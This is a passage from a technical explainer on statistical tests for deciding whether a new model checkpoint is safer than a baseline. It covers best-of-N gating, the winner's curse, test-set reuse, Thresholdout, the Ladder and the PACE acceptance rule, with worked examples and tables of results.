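A developer could do something similar by sending some kinds of requests to the new checkpoint and the rest to the old one. The developer would have to run both models and sort requests reliably. The fresh test would also have to cover the combined system, including its sorting mistakes.

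### A rule for best-of-N sampling

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a second model, the scorer, picks the one it rates highest. A larger N always raises the scorer's rating of the chosen response but can make the actual results worse, because it gives the scorer more chances to pick a bad response that it overrates.

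Their rule computes simultaneous lower confidence limits on the improvement for every N. It chooses the N with the highest limit if that limit is above zero, and otherwise keeps N = 1, the ordinary model. Because the limits are simultaneous, the same graded responses can be used for both the choice and the test.

Schweisthal and colleagues chose N using 3,973 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with one graded response to each. They compared two ways to estimate accuracy. One reweights the graded responses, and the other also uses predicted grades to reduce noise. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with N = 1, and how often the chosen N lowered accuracy, over 100 repetitions.

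| Model and scorer | Estimate | Highest estimate: change | Highest estimate: harmful choices | Gate: change | Gate: harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | Reweighted | −0.84 points | 77% | 0.00 points | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | With predictions | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | Reweighted | +2.57 | 0% | +0.38 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | With predictions | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |
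| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | Reweighted | +21.86 | 0% | +16.17 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | With predictions | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 | 0% |

In the first two rows, N = 1 was the best choice, so any other choice did harm. The gate sharply reduced harmful choices, but 14% is well above the 5% it was meant to allow. The confidence intervals were too narrow when N was large. At N = 256, the 3,973 problems carried only as much information as about 25, and nominal 95% intervals based on predictions contained the true accuracy 85% of the time.

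Using the reweighted estimate led to far fewer harmful choices, but it gave up most of the available gain with Qwen and the Skywork scorer. These results are for mathematics. A safety team could use the same rule with a judge's verdicts in place of correct answers, but it would need enough graded responses of the kind that are selected when N is large.

### Choosing a setting with a guaranteed risk level

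Sometimes a team wants to meet a fixed limit instead of beating a baseline. For example, it may have 20 possible settings for a filter that blocks harmful responses, and want a harm rate of at most 2%. A family of methods called learn-then-test treats this as a set of significance tests:

1. List the settings before looking at the test results.
2. For each setting, test the null hypothesis that its harm rate is above 2%.
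3. Correct for the number of settings, so that the chance of passing any unsafe one is at most 5%.
4. Choose freely among the settings that pass, such as the one that blocks the fewest harmless responses.

With 400 prompts and a Bonferroni correction for 20 settings, a setting passes only if it lets through no unsafe responses. One unsafe response gives a p-value of 0.0028, just above the threshold of 0.0025.

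A selection set can make this less strict. The team uses it to rank the settings from most to least likely to pass, then tests them in that order on fresh prompts, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe setting on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each setting can now pass with up to three unsafe responses out of 400. However, the team never tests a safe setting that comes after one that fails.

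The e-values described in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* can also replace the p-values in this procedure.

### The objection that gates block progress

Critics argue, with good evidence, that such gates favour small changes and often return the baseline. In the running example, with 400 prompts split evenly, 73% of the time the team fails to certify a candidate that is 3 points safer. Cho and colleagues developed their method because earlier ones returned the baseline too often, and *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) found that the standard way of guarding against the worst case can be too conservative. Keeping the baseline can also mean that users continue to get harmful responses that a better model would have refused.

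Supporters can reply that small changes have advantages. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) describes a method that makes only a few changes with large expected benefits, so that a person such as a clinician can review them. A developer can also make several small improvements in succession, but the risk of error then adds up. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the error rate over k rounds from twice the one-round limit to k times that limit. Ten rounds at the 5% level could therefore have an error rate of up to 50%.

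The preference for small changes weakens as the test gets larger. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that their gate comes to choose the best available N as the data grow. Candidates A and B show the same effect. On about 820 fresh prompts, B would pass 80% of the time and A almost always. CSPI's rule would then favour B, because 80% of B's 3 points is 2.4, which is more than A's 2 points.

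## When the baseline was itself picked for its score

The baseline model now in use was often chosen through an earlier comparison of the same kind. If a team picked it as the best of 20 checkpoints and reuses its score from that comparison, its recorded harm rate is probably too low. A new checkpoint then has to beat a score that the baseline would be unlikely to get again, so the winner's curse makes an improvement harder to confirm.

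### Which model was lucky

Define a model's luck as its true harm rate minus its measured one, so that positive luck makes it look safer. Then

measured gain = true gain + candidate's luck − baseline's luck.

Luck that both models share, such as an easy set of prompts, cancels out of the difference between their scores. A team that picks a model by its score tends to pick one that was lucky, so the direction of the bias depends on which of the two models the team picked using these test results.

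If the team picked only the candidate for its score, the measured gain is too high. In the running example, the best-scoring of 20 checkpoints that are all as safe as the baseline looks 2.8 points safer on average.

Now suppose the team picked the baseline as the best of 20 equally safe checkpoints on 400 prompts, and then tests one new checkpoint on the same prompts. The baseline's true harm rate is 10%, but its recorded rate is 7.2% on average. The new checkpoint has a true harm rate of 8% and scores 8% on average. It is 2 points better than the baseline, but on average it measures 0.8 points worse.

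This makes false certification very rare, but it also blocks most good checkpoints. A checkpoint with a true gain of 3 points would pass a 5% gate 41% of the time against a baseline not picked for its score, but only about 2.5% of the time against the recorded score of the best of 20.

A team may have picked both the candidate and the baseline by score. In the next table, the candidate is always the best-scoring of 20 models, no model is truly safer than any other, and all the errors are independent.

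| How the team picked the baseline | Average error in the measured gain | Chance that the winning candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Not by its score | +2.8 points | 34% |
| Best of 2 | +2.0 points | 15% |
| Best of 5 | +1.1 points | 3% |
| Best of 20 | 0 | 0.1% |

The chance in the last row is far below 5% because the highest scores of two large groups vary less than two ordinary scores do. If the team measures the baseline again on fresh prompts but keeps the candidate's selection score, the baseline's score is no longer inflated on average, and the chance of a false certification returns to 34%.

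Hu and Tang found signs of this cancellation when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In rounds where the system had already used the same 16 questions to pick the current instruction, the measured gains of accepted rewrites were too high by 5.2 points on average. Hu and Tang's model predicted an overestimate of 9.7 points for fresh questions. With 256 questions, the overestimate was 0.5 points, compared with a predicted 1.1 for fresh questions. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause of the difference. A rewrite can share some of the current instruction's luck, which could reduce the overestimate too.

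### Testing one update on the prompts that chose its parent

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, designed a test for the case where the team picked only the baseline by its score. They call the baseline the parent and the new model, which is a further-trained version of it, the child. Their procedure, Hybrid Certified, has five steps:

1. Score several possible parents on a panel of questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and keep the parent with the highest score.
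2. Train one child from it, using data, settings and random seeds chosen without looking at the panel results.
3. Run the child on the same panel and compare its answers with the parent's recorded ones.
4. Spend any remaining budget on running both models on fresh questions.
5. Accept the child if the exact one-sided McNemar test on all the questions gives a p-value of 5% or less.

Reusing the panel saves money because the parent's answers already exist, so each reused question needs only one new response instead of two. With a panel of 256 questions and a budget of 334 responses, the team can compare the models on all 256 reused questions and 39 fresh ones, for a total of 295, compared with 167 if it used only fresh questions.

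### Why false upgrades stay at or below 5%

Chen and Li proved that a child no better than its parent passes the test at most 5% of the time, whichever candidate parent is picked. This holds for any number of questions and any correlation between the candidate parents' results on the same question.

Showing that the measured gain is too low on average isn't enough. In Chen and Li's example of five closely related questions, the child fixes the parent's errors on all five 10% of the time and causes five new failures 90% of the time. Its average gain is strongly negative, yet it passes the test 10% of the time, because five fixes and no new failures give a p-value of 1/32.

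The proof uses the discordant pairs, the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the child is no better than its parent and the questions are independent, each pair is like a separate coin toss with at most a 50% chance of being a fix (a question the child gets right and the parent gets wrong). Without any selection, the McNemar test would therefore keep the error rate at or below 5%.

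We also know that this parent won. It was wrong on every question the child fixed and right on every question the child newly failed. Changing a new failure into a fix therefore takes away one of the parent's correct answers, which can't help it win. The child needs many fixes to pass, but each one makes it less likely that its parent would have been chosen.

The FKG inequality applies to two events that depend on the same set of independent coin tosses. If extra heads can only make the first event more likely and the second less likely, learning that the second happened can't raise the chance of the first. Here the heads are fixes, the first event is the child passing, and the second is the parent winning. Knowing that the parent won therefore can't raise the child's chance of passing above 5%.

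The parent's lead over any rival is 0 or 1 on a question the parent gets right, and 0 or −1 on a question it gets wrong, so changing a new failure into a fix never increases that lead. The proof needs no other fact about the rivals, so it holds even if the candidates' results are strongly correlated.

The average bias can reverse when the child is truly worse. Chen and Li construct a case where reusing the panel understates how much worse the child is. The 5% limit still holds, because the selection changes how often the two models differ without making a fix more likely than a new failure.

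### Conditions that a safety team could break

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The questions are independent draws from one population, including any fresh ones.
- The team picks the parent with the highest number of correct answers, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The test uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as the selection.
- The team fixes how it will train the child without using the panel results.
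- The 5% limit applies to one update, so errors can accumulate over several.

A safety benchmark with ten phrasings of each request would break the first condition. A team would break the second if it picked the parent by a mix of safety and capability, or by how severe the parent's unsafe responses were. Changing the judge between the selection and the test would break the third.

The condition on training may be the hardest to meet. Safety teams often read a model's unsafe responses and train the next version to avoid those mistakes. If the responses come from the panel, the child may learn to handle those prompts without becoming safer in general. It would then have many fixes on the panel, and the theorem would give no protection. The team could avoid this by drawing training examples from a separate set of prompts.

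### Results with Qwen and Mistral models

Chen and Li's accuracy experiments consist of 224 cohorts, each a complete run of choosing a parent, training a child and testing it. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on two tasks with one correct answer per question. The tasks, which don't measure safety, are producing grammatical forms of Finnish and Turkish words and identifying the purpose of a bank customer's message.

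Chen and Li planned 112 cohorts as a direct test of the method, each with three possible parents and a panel of 256 questions. They measured the real change in accuracy on a separate test set. In half of the cohorts, the child got balanced training that was likely to help. In a quarter, it trained on only one language or half of the message categories, which tends to make a model forget the rest. In the remaining quarter, it trained repeatedly on 64 examples.

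The table compares Hybrid Certified with an equal-budget test on fresh questions, and with a rule that accepts any positive measured gain on Hybrid Certified's questions. Accuracy changes are relative to always keeping the parent.

| Task and rule | Balanced updates accepted | Other updates accepted | Average change in accuracy | Responses saved per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms, Hybrid Certified | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | +4.5 points | 45.5 of 334 |
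| Word forms, fresh test | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | +4.7 points | 25.6 of 334 |
| Word forms, any measured gain | 32 of 32 | 4 of 32 | +5.2 points | 0 |
| Bank messages, Hybrid Certified | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | +5.4 points | 96.1 of 256 |
| Bank messages, fresh test | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | +5.1 points | 48.2 of 256 |
| Bank messages, any measured gain | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | +5.9 points | 0 |

These results do not establish a difference in accuracy between Hybrid Certified and the fresh test. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +0.3 points on word forms and from −0.9 to +1.4 points on bank messages. The comparison was demanding because Chen and Li gave the fresh test a slightly looser threshold of 0.057, after proving that its error rate would stay below 5%.

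Both tests blocked nearly all the updates from harmful training. Hybrid Certified accepted one, which scored 1.9 points better than its parent on the separate test and so may have been a real improvement. It accepted none of the 53 children that did no better than their parents on the separate test. But by the rule of three, even 53 independent trials without an error could occur with an error rate as high as 5.7%, and many of these children were easy to reject because they were much worse than their parents. The evidence for the 5% guarantee therefore comes more from the proof than from these counts.

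Accepting any measured gain gave the highest average accuracy on both tasks. Half the updates came from balanced training and were mostly large improvements, so rejecting a good one lowered the average more than occasionally accepting a bad one. But on the word-forms task, three of the four updates this rule accepted from harmful training scored worse than their parents on the separate test. A safety team that considers a false certification much worse than a missed improvement would have reason to prefer the stricter tests.

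### When reusing the panel is worth it

Across the accuracy studies, the chosen parents scored 1.30 to 3.27 points higher on the panel than on separate questions. Less than half of this chance advantage carried over to their children's scores, so the panel understated the children's gains by 1.07 to 1.75 points on average. Reusing the panel helps only if the extra questions make up for this understatement.

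They did so in the other 112 cohorts, which came from earlier experiments on word forms. Every child in those experiments did better than its parent on separate questions. Hybrid Certified accepted 99 of the children and the fresh test accepted 86, which raised average accuracy by 1.03 points. This evidence is weaker than the planned comparison, because Chen and Li analysed the old results afterwards and changed the fresh test after seeing some of them.

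They also derived an approximate rule for choosing between the methods. With equal budgets, reuse gives more power if the panel understates the gain by less than about 25% to 29% of its true size, depending on the budget. For a true gain of 3 points, the limit is about 0.8 points. Luck would raise the score of the best of 20 independent checkpoints on 400 prompts by 2.8 points, so a fresh test would be better unless the new checkpoint shared most of that luck.

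Reuse becomes less attractive as the number of candidate parents grows. Chen and Li simulated a true gain of 5 points, with different results on 22% of questions. Hybrid Certified detected the gain about 53% of the time with one parent and between 26% and 47% of the time with ten, depending on how strongly the parents' results were correlated. The fresh test detected it about 36% of the time in both cases.

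Hybrid Certified can also stop early without changing its decision. If the parent answered a question correctly, the child can only match it or cause a new failure. The test can therefore reject the child once it would fail even with the best possible results on the remaining questions, and accept it once it would pass even with the worst. On bank messages, stopping early made 65% of the responses unnecessary for children trained on half of the categories and 71% for those trained on 64 examples. Chen and Li calculated these figures from complete sets of recorded answers and did not measure time or money.

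The method has another drawback when the baseline rarely fails. If the best of 20 checkpoints gave no unsafe responses to the selection prompts, a new checkpoint can't fix any failures on them, so the five or more fixes it needs to pass must come from fresh prompts. The reused prompts can then provide evidence that the new checkpoint is worse, but not that it is better.

### Many candidates and one fixed baseline

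The theorem doesn't cover the usual safety case, in which a team tests many updates on a panel, picks the best one, and compares it with a fixed baseline. The chosen update's luck then increases the measured gain, so the error rate can be far above 5%.

Chen and Li show that even two updates can break the limit. In their example, a panel has 19 questions of three equally common kinds. The parent can answer only one kind, and each of its two children can answer only one of the other kinds, so all three models are equally accurate. Either child alone passes the test 2.8% of the time. If the team picks the child that scores higher on the panel, that child passes 5.3% of the time.

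This excess is small because there are only two children and the exact test is very strict with so few questions, so a team with many updates still needs fresh prompts or a correction for the number of updates. After the winner replaces the baseline, the team could use Hybrid Certified to test one later update against the winner on the old panel, if the other conditions hold.

### Baselines that look worse than they are

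A baseline with an unluckily bad score has the opposite effect. Suppose its true harm rate is 10% but its recorded rate is 11.5%, one standard error worse. A single candidate with the same true rate, named in advance, then passes a 5% gate about 9% of the time. If the baseline's recorded rate is 13%, the candidate passes 37% of the time. The gate's error rate averages 5% over all the scores the baseline could have had, but a team that keeps using one unluckily bad score has the higher error rate in every comparison.

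Choosing among several baseline scores makes this worse. If a team tests the baseline on five sets of 400 prompts and reports the worst result, it overstates the gain by 1.7 points on average.

Measuring the baseline again for every comparison also has a drawback. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) studied a simple search method that keeps one solution, makes a random change and accepts the new version if it scores at least as well. They proved that, on a standard test problem, the method can tolerate frequent measurement errors if it stores the current solution's score. If it measures that solution again each time, it becomes impractically slow unless errors are very rare, because any new measurement may score the current solution too low and let a worse one replace it.

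That result concerns a long search, in which a better solution can later replace a bad one. For a release decision, a team can run both models once on the same fresh prompts and use a test that allows for the errors in both scores.

#### Scores measured under other conditions

A recorded score can also mislead if the test has changed since. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one, which would be unfair however many patients it included.

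Studies define the success rate of an attack in different ways. Some sample many responses to each request and judge the one that looks most harmful, while others judge a single response. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe response on each independent attempt. Its harm rate is 2% with one attempt per request, but 18% with ten attempts if a request counts as a failure when any of the ten responses is unsafe. A team that compared a baseline's old ten-attempt score with a new checkpoint's one-attempt score would see a 16-point difference even if the two models were identical.

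Changing the judge alone can create a false gain. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to several automated judges. The harm rate was 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. A team that scored its baseline with the moderation tool and then switched to HarmBench would measure a gain of 5.8 points without changing the model. That gain is more than four standard errors, so it would easily pass a significance test.

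The same judge can also be more accurate on one model than on another. Wan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat under the same attack. HarmBench gave Llama-2 a higher harm rate than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while the moderation tool gave it a lower one (3.5% against 7.7%). When one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, the rates were similar, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The moderation tool had flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the researcher did not count as harmful, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons.

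Changing the cut-off has a similar effect. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or higher as unsafe gave a harm rate of 4.6%, and counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%. A team therefore needs to keep the baseline's responses as well as its score, so the current judge can relabel them.

#### Prompts chosen because the baseline failed

Running both models under identical conditions doesn't make the comparison fair if the team chose the prompts because the baseline handled them badly. For example, OpenAI built its main safety prompts around weaknesses of its existing models, which puts those models at a disadvantage against a new one with different weaknesses.

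As an extreme example, suppose a baseline and a candidate are equally safe. Each fails on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails. On a test made up only of the baseline's failures, the baseline has a harm rate of 100% and the candidate has one of 50%. A longer test of this kind would make the false gain more statistically significant. If the team instead used every prompt on which either model failed, both would have a harm rate of 67%.

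## Reusing the same test set for many decisions

A significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the team built the candidate without using results from the test set. Teams often score a few checkpoints, study the results, build new checkpoints and score those on the same prompts. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because earlier results shape the later candidates. A test at the 5% level can then have an error rate much higher than 5%.

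### How a new candidate inherits old luck

Suppose the 400 prompts cover 20 topics, with 20 prompts each. The team writes two versions of the model's standing instructions, each with a separate passage for every topic. Neither version makes the model safer, so each produces about 40 unsafe responses. The team then builds a third version by taking, for each topic, the passage that produced fewer unsafe responses.

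If the two versions' errors are independent and the model always responds to a prompt in the same way, the third version will give only about 25 unsafe responses to these prompts, a harm rate of 6.3%. Its harm rate on new prompts will be 10%. A gate that accepts 29 or fewer unsafe responses passes this version about 83% of the time, compared with 3.6% for an equally safe model chosen in advance.

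A Bonferroni correction for three candidates hardly helps, because the third version would still pass about 70% of the time. The correction would have to count every version the team might have built after seeing the results. With two choices for each of 20 topics, that is about a million versions.

Only some kinds of luck carry over like this. If the model scored well because random decoding happened to produce refusals, running it again removes that advantage. But if a passage happens to suit the particular prompts in the test, the advantage returns whenever the team reuses those prompts.

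Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated the problem on a larger scale. They labelled 20,000 examples by coin toss, gave each 10,000 random attributes, and set half the examples aside as a holdout to check results. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, and combined the 500 that looked best. The combination was right on more than 63% of the holdout, although nothing can predict a coin toss more than half the time. The excess of 13 points is about 26 standard errors, so resampling the data would not have revealed the mistake.

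### How large the error can become

If a team fixes k candidates in advance and scores them on the same n prompts, the largest error in those scores grows roughly as √(log(k)/n). Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the error can grow as fast as √(k/n) if the team uses earlier scores to choose later candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to produce an error that large in a prediction contest. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 400 yes-or-no questions and 400 random submissions, the vote should score about 71% on those questions, compared with about 57% for the best single submission.

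The possible error depends on how much the team learns from each test. Suppose it tests 20 candidates in turn on the same 400 prompts and uses what it learns about each one to build the next. The table gives a margin of error that holds for all 20 measured harm rates at once, 95% of the time, however the team uses the results. The margin comes from a cautious formula, so typical errors are much smaller.

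| What the team learns after each test | Candidates it might build | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 9.1 points |
| Pass or fail, with at most one pass | 210 | 10.6 points |
| Pass or fail | About 1 million | 14.8 points |
| The exact harm rate | About 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 38.3 points |

When the team sees exact harm rates, each test has 401 possible results, and each could lead to a different next candidate. Reducing the margin from 38.3 points to 9.1 would take about 10,800 prompts.

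A team can therefore reuse a test set quite safely if developers learn very little from each test. Suppose they learn only whether each candidate passed, and stop at the first pass. Each new candidate then follows nothing but failures, so the test prompts can affect whether it gets built but not how it is designed. If the team sets a limit of 20 tests in advance, the ordinary Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 per test keeps the risk of a false certification at 5% or less.

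Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this for a method they call SparseValidate. The chance that an adaptively chosen candidate passes by luck is at most the chance for a candidate fixed in advance times the number of possible sequences of earlier answers. If the developers continue after one pass, the count in this example rises from 20 to 210 and the threshold falls to 0.00024. The developers also must not see which prompts a candidate failed.

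### The reusable holdout

A team usually wants more than a pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that also returns scores, but reveals as little as possible about the holdout. A safety team could use its selection set for the initial score:

1. Score the candidate on the selection set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus or minus some random noise, return the selection-set score.
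3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the selection-set score is roughly right, the developers learn only that the holdout score is close to it. Otherwise, they get a corrected score with noise added, which hides the effect of any single prompt. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data.

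The number of items the holdout needs grows roughly as B·log(m)/τ², where B is the budget of corrections, m is the number of questions and τ is the permitted error. For large budgets, the factor B is replaced by about √B. The number of questions can therefore be very large, provided that few of them reveal overfitting (a score that is better on the reused items than on new ones). *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the limit on the number of bad hypotheses as a weakness of the method.

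The proven guarantee requires too many prompts for a safety benchmark. By the paper's formula, answering 20 questions to within 5 points, with a budget of one correction and 95% confidence, would take about 4.5 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiments used less noise. With the random labels, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50% instead of 63%. When 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, the method still found a good combination.

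### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt worked on a narrower problem. A contest leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, so it doesn't have to reveal the others. Their method, the Ladder, handles each new entry as follows:

1. Compute its score on the leaderboard's test items.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
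3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

This limits what a contestant can learn. If each drop must exceed 2 points, for instance, the lowest harm rate so far can drop at most 50 times, however many candidates the team tests. Every other test shows only that the candidate did not improve enough. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. No method can do better than about √(log k/n). An ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score can have an error of about √(k/n).

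The proven limit is again too loose for small tests. With 20 candidates and 400 prompts, even the best choice of margin guarantees only that the error is at most about 42 points.

A practical version of the Ladder replaces the fixed margin with a significance test. It publishes a new score if the entry beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference, which corresponds to a significance level of roughly 15%. If two checkpoints get different verdicts on 8% of 400 prompts, the new one needs about six fewer unsafe responses to pass. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test heuristic because the entries may depend on earlier results and the test is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

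In their experiments, this version withstood the attack with random submissions. On a leaderboard with 4,000 items, ordinary scoring made the final entry look much better than chance, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of as many random entries as the attack used. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real photo-quality prediction contest, and the ranking was almost the same as the official one.

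The protection weakens if contestants have several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error below a given size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in one company could cause the same problem if each gets its own feedback and they share what they learn.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

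Researchers have reused some test sets for years with little apparent harm. The best-known examples are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describe new test sets built by closely following the original procedures. The classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

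The ImageNet study attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder, not to reuse. If reuse had caused it, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. It compared the rankings on a public test set, which contestants could check their entries against repeatedly, with the final rankings, which were based on a separate set used only once.

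Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. Researchers who use the scores only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder.

Mania and colleagues offer another explanation: different models make similar errors. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 were right on the same 28% of images and wrong on the same 5%. Mania and colleagues also collected 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy from 320 CIFAR-10 training runs, and these agreed far more often than expected by chance.

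A standard calculation shows that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracies of about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, all to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. The measured accuracies of similar models tend to be off in the same direction, so accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that models err independently on every image outside a set that all of them get right.

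This explanation is much less reassuring for a safety test with 400 prompts. The standard error of a 10% harm rate is 1.5 points, so even a single model's score is more than 1 point off about half the time. Being able to test four times as many models doesn't help if the test is too short to measure one accurately. Safety verdicts may well be about as strongly correlated as ImageNet results. If two checkpoints each have a harm rate of 10% and their verdicts differ on 8% of prompts, the correlation is 0.56, compared with about 0.59 for two typical ImageNet classifiers. But with those correlations, the best of 20 equally good models would look about 1.9 points too good on the safety test and only 0.2 points too good on ImageNet, mainly because the safety test is shorter.

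The retests also support a weaker claim than a safety team usually needs. They covered years in which classifier accuracy rose a great deal, and the better classifiers stayed better on new images. A release decision may depend on a gain of only 2 or 3 points. It may also depend on the harm rate itself, and the retests don't show that the original scores were accurate, since scores fell on the new images. Developers who train a model on responses that failed the test also adapt to the prompts much more directly than they would by comparing scores.

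### PACE and the cost of keeping every improvement

Some AI systems now automate the cycle of testing and changing. One model proposes a change to the system's instructions, and the system tries it on a small test set and keeps it if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that such systems keep changes that only appear to help, because they reuse a noisy test set hundreds of times, and proposes a stricter rule for accepting changes.

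PACE compares the new version with the current one on the same items and treats each discordant pair as a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of it that the new version will be the better one. In general, for a bet of size λ,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ) after a fix, or × (1 − λ) after a new failure.

With λ = 0.5, a fix multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a new failure halves it. PACE accepts the change once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when the error level α is 5%. If the items run out first, it rejects the change.

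If the new version is no better, fixes are at most as likely as new failures, so the bets are fair or unfavourable and the average wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20, the level at which PACE accepts the change, is therefore at most 5%. This limit holds even though PACE checks the wealth after every item, whereas checking that often would raise the error rate of an ordinary test.

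PACE's flexibility reduces its statistical power. Eight fixes in a row are enough to pass, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The candidate with 22 fixes and 10 new failures passes the ordinary McNemar test if the team named it in advance. Under PACE, it would end with a wealth of only 7.3, so it could pass only if enough of the fixes came early.

Betting half of the wealth is also too aggressive for small gains, because the wealth tends to shrink unless more than 63% of the discordant pairs are fixes. If verdicts differ on 8% of prompts, a checkpoint with a true gain of 3 points has fixes in 69% of those pairs and would typically need about 600 prompts to pass. With a true gain of 2 points, the share is 62.5%, so even a very long test might never accept the checkpoint. A smaller bet would solve this.

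ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused test items, mostly in mathematics, and checked each accepted change on 120 separate items. A change counted as false if accuracy on those separate items did not rise, and as harmful if it fell. In the controlled runs, the starting instructions included a bad sentence whose removal would greatly improve accuracy.

| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Final gain in accuracy |
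|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, keep if better | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters, keep if better | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the one large improvement in each run and nothing else. But there were only five runs per model, and ten correct decisions are compatible with a true rate of false changes as high as 26%. The 20-point advantage with the larger model is also uncertain, because the results of keep-if-better varied widely between runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did just as well as PACE here, but PACE could stop early, which reduced evaluations by about 18%.

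In other runs, no large improvement was available and the models' answers were random. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most 0.3 changes per run and kept accuracy close to its starting level. Its reported rate of false changes was 33% for two of the three models, but each of those figures is based on about one accepted change.

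#### A guarantee for each candidate

The 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time. If a system tries 100 changes that do not help, PACE could accept five of them on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and tried a method that controls errors across a series of tests, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

Reusing test items can also undermine the betting argument, which requires that, for a change that does not help, each new discordant pair is no more likely to be a fix than a new failure. This may no longer hold if earlier results on the same items helped shape the change. The third set of instructions in the earlier example would produce mostly fixes on the old prompts without being any safer, and PACE could easily accept it. PACE lets a team check the results of one test as often as it likes, but it does not correct for reusing items that influenced the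 change. The theorem does not cover the effect of reuse over a whole run, which ZayxShawn treats as a matter for experiment.

### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang studied that question with automatic loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. They wrote down their hypotheses and methods before the main experiment, which had four combinations of model and task and eight runs for each rule. To separate the effects of scoring from those of training on the test, they showed the model examples of mistakes from questions that weren't used for scoring.

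When only a few questions were reused, the final score on them was far too high. It exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Hu and Tang also tested whether stricter rules would improve the final result. One was an exact McNemar test at the 5% level. Another, called select-then-confirm, chose the rewrite that scored best on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

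#### The Bayesian threshold

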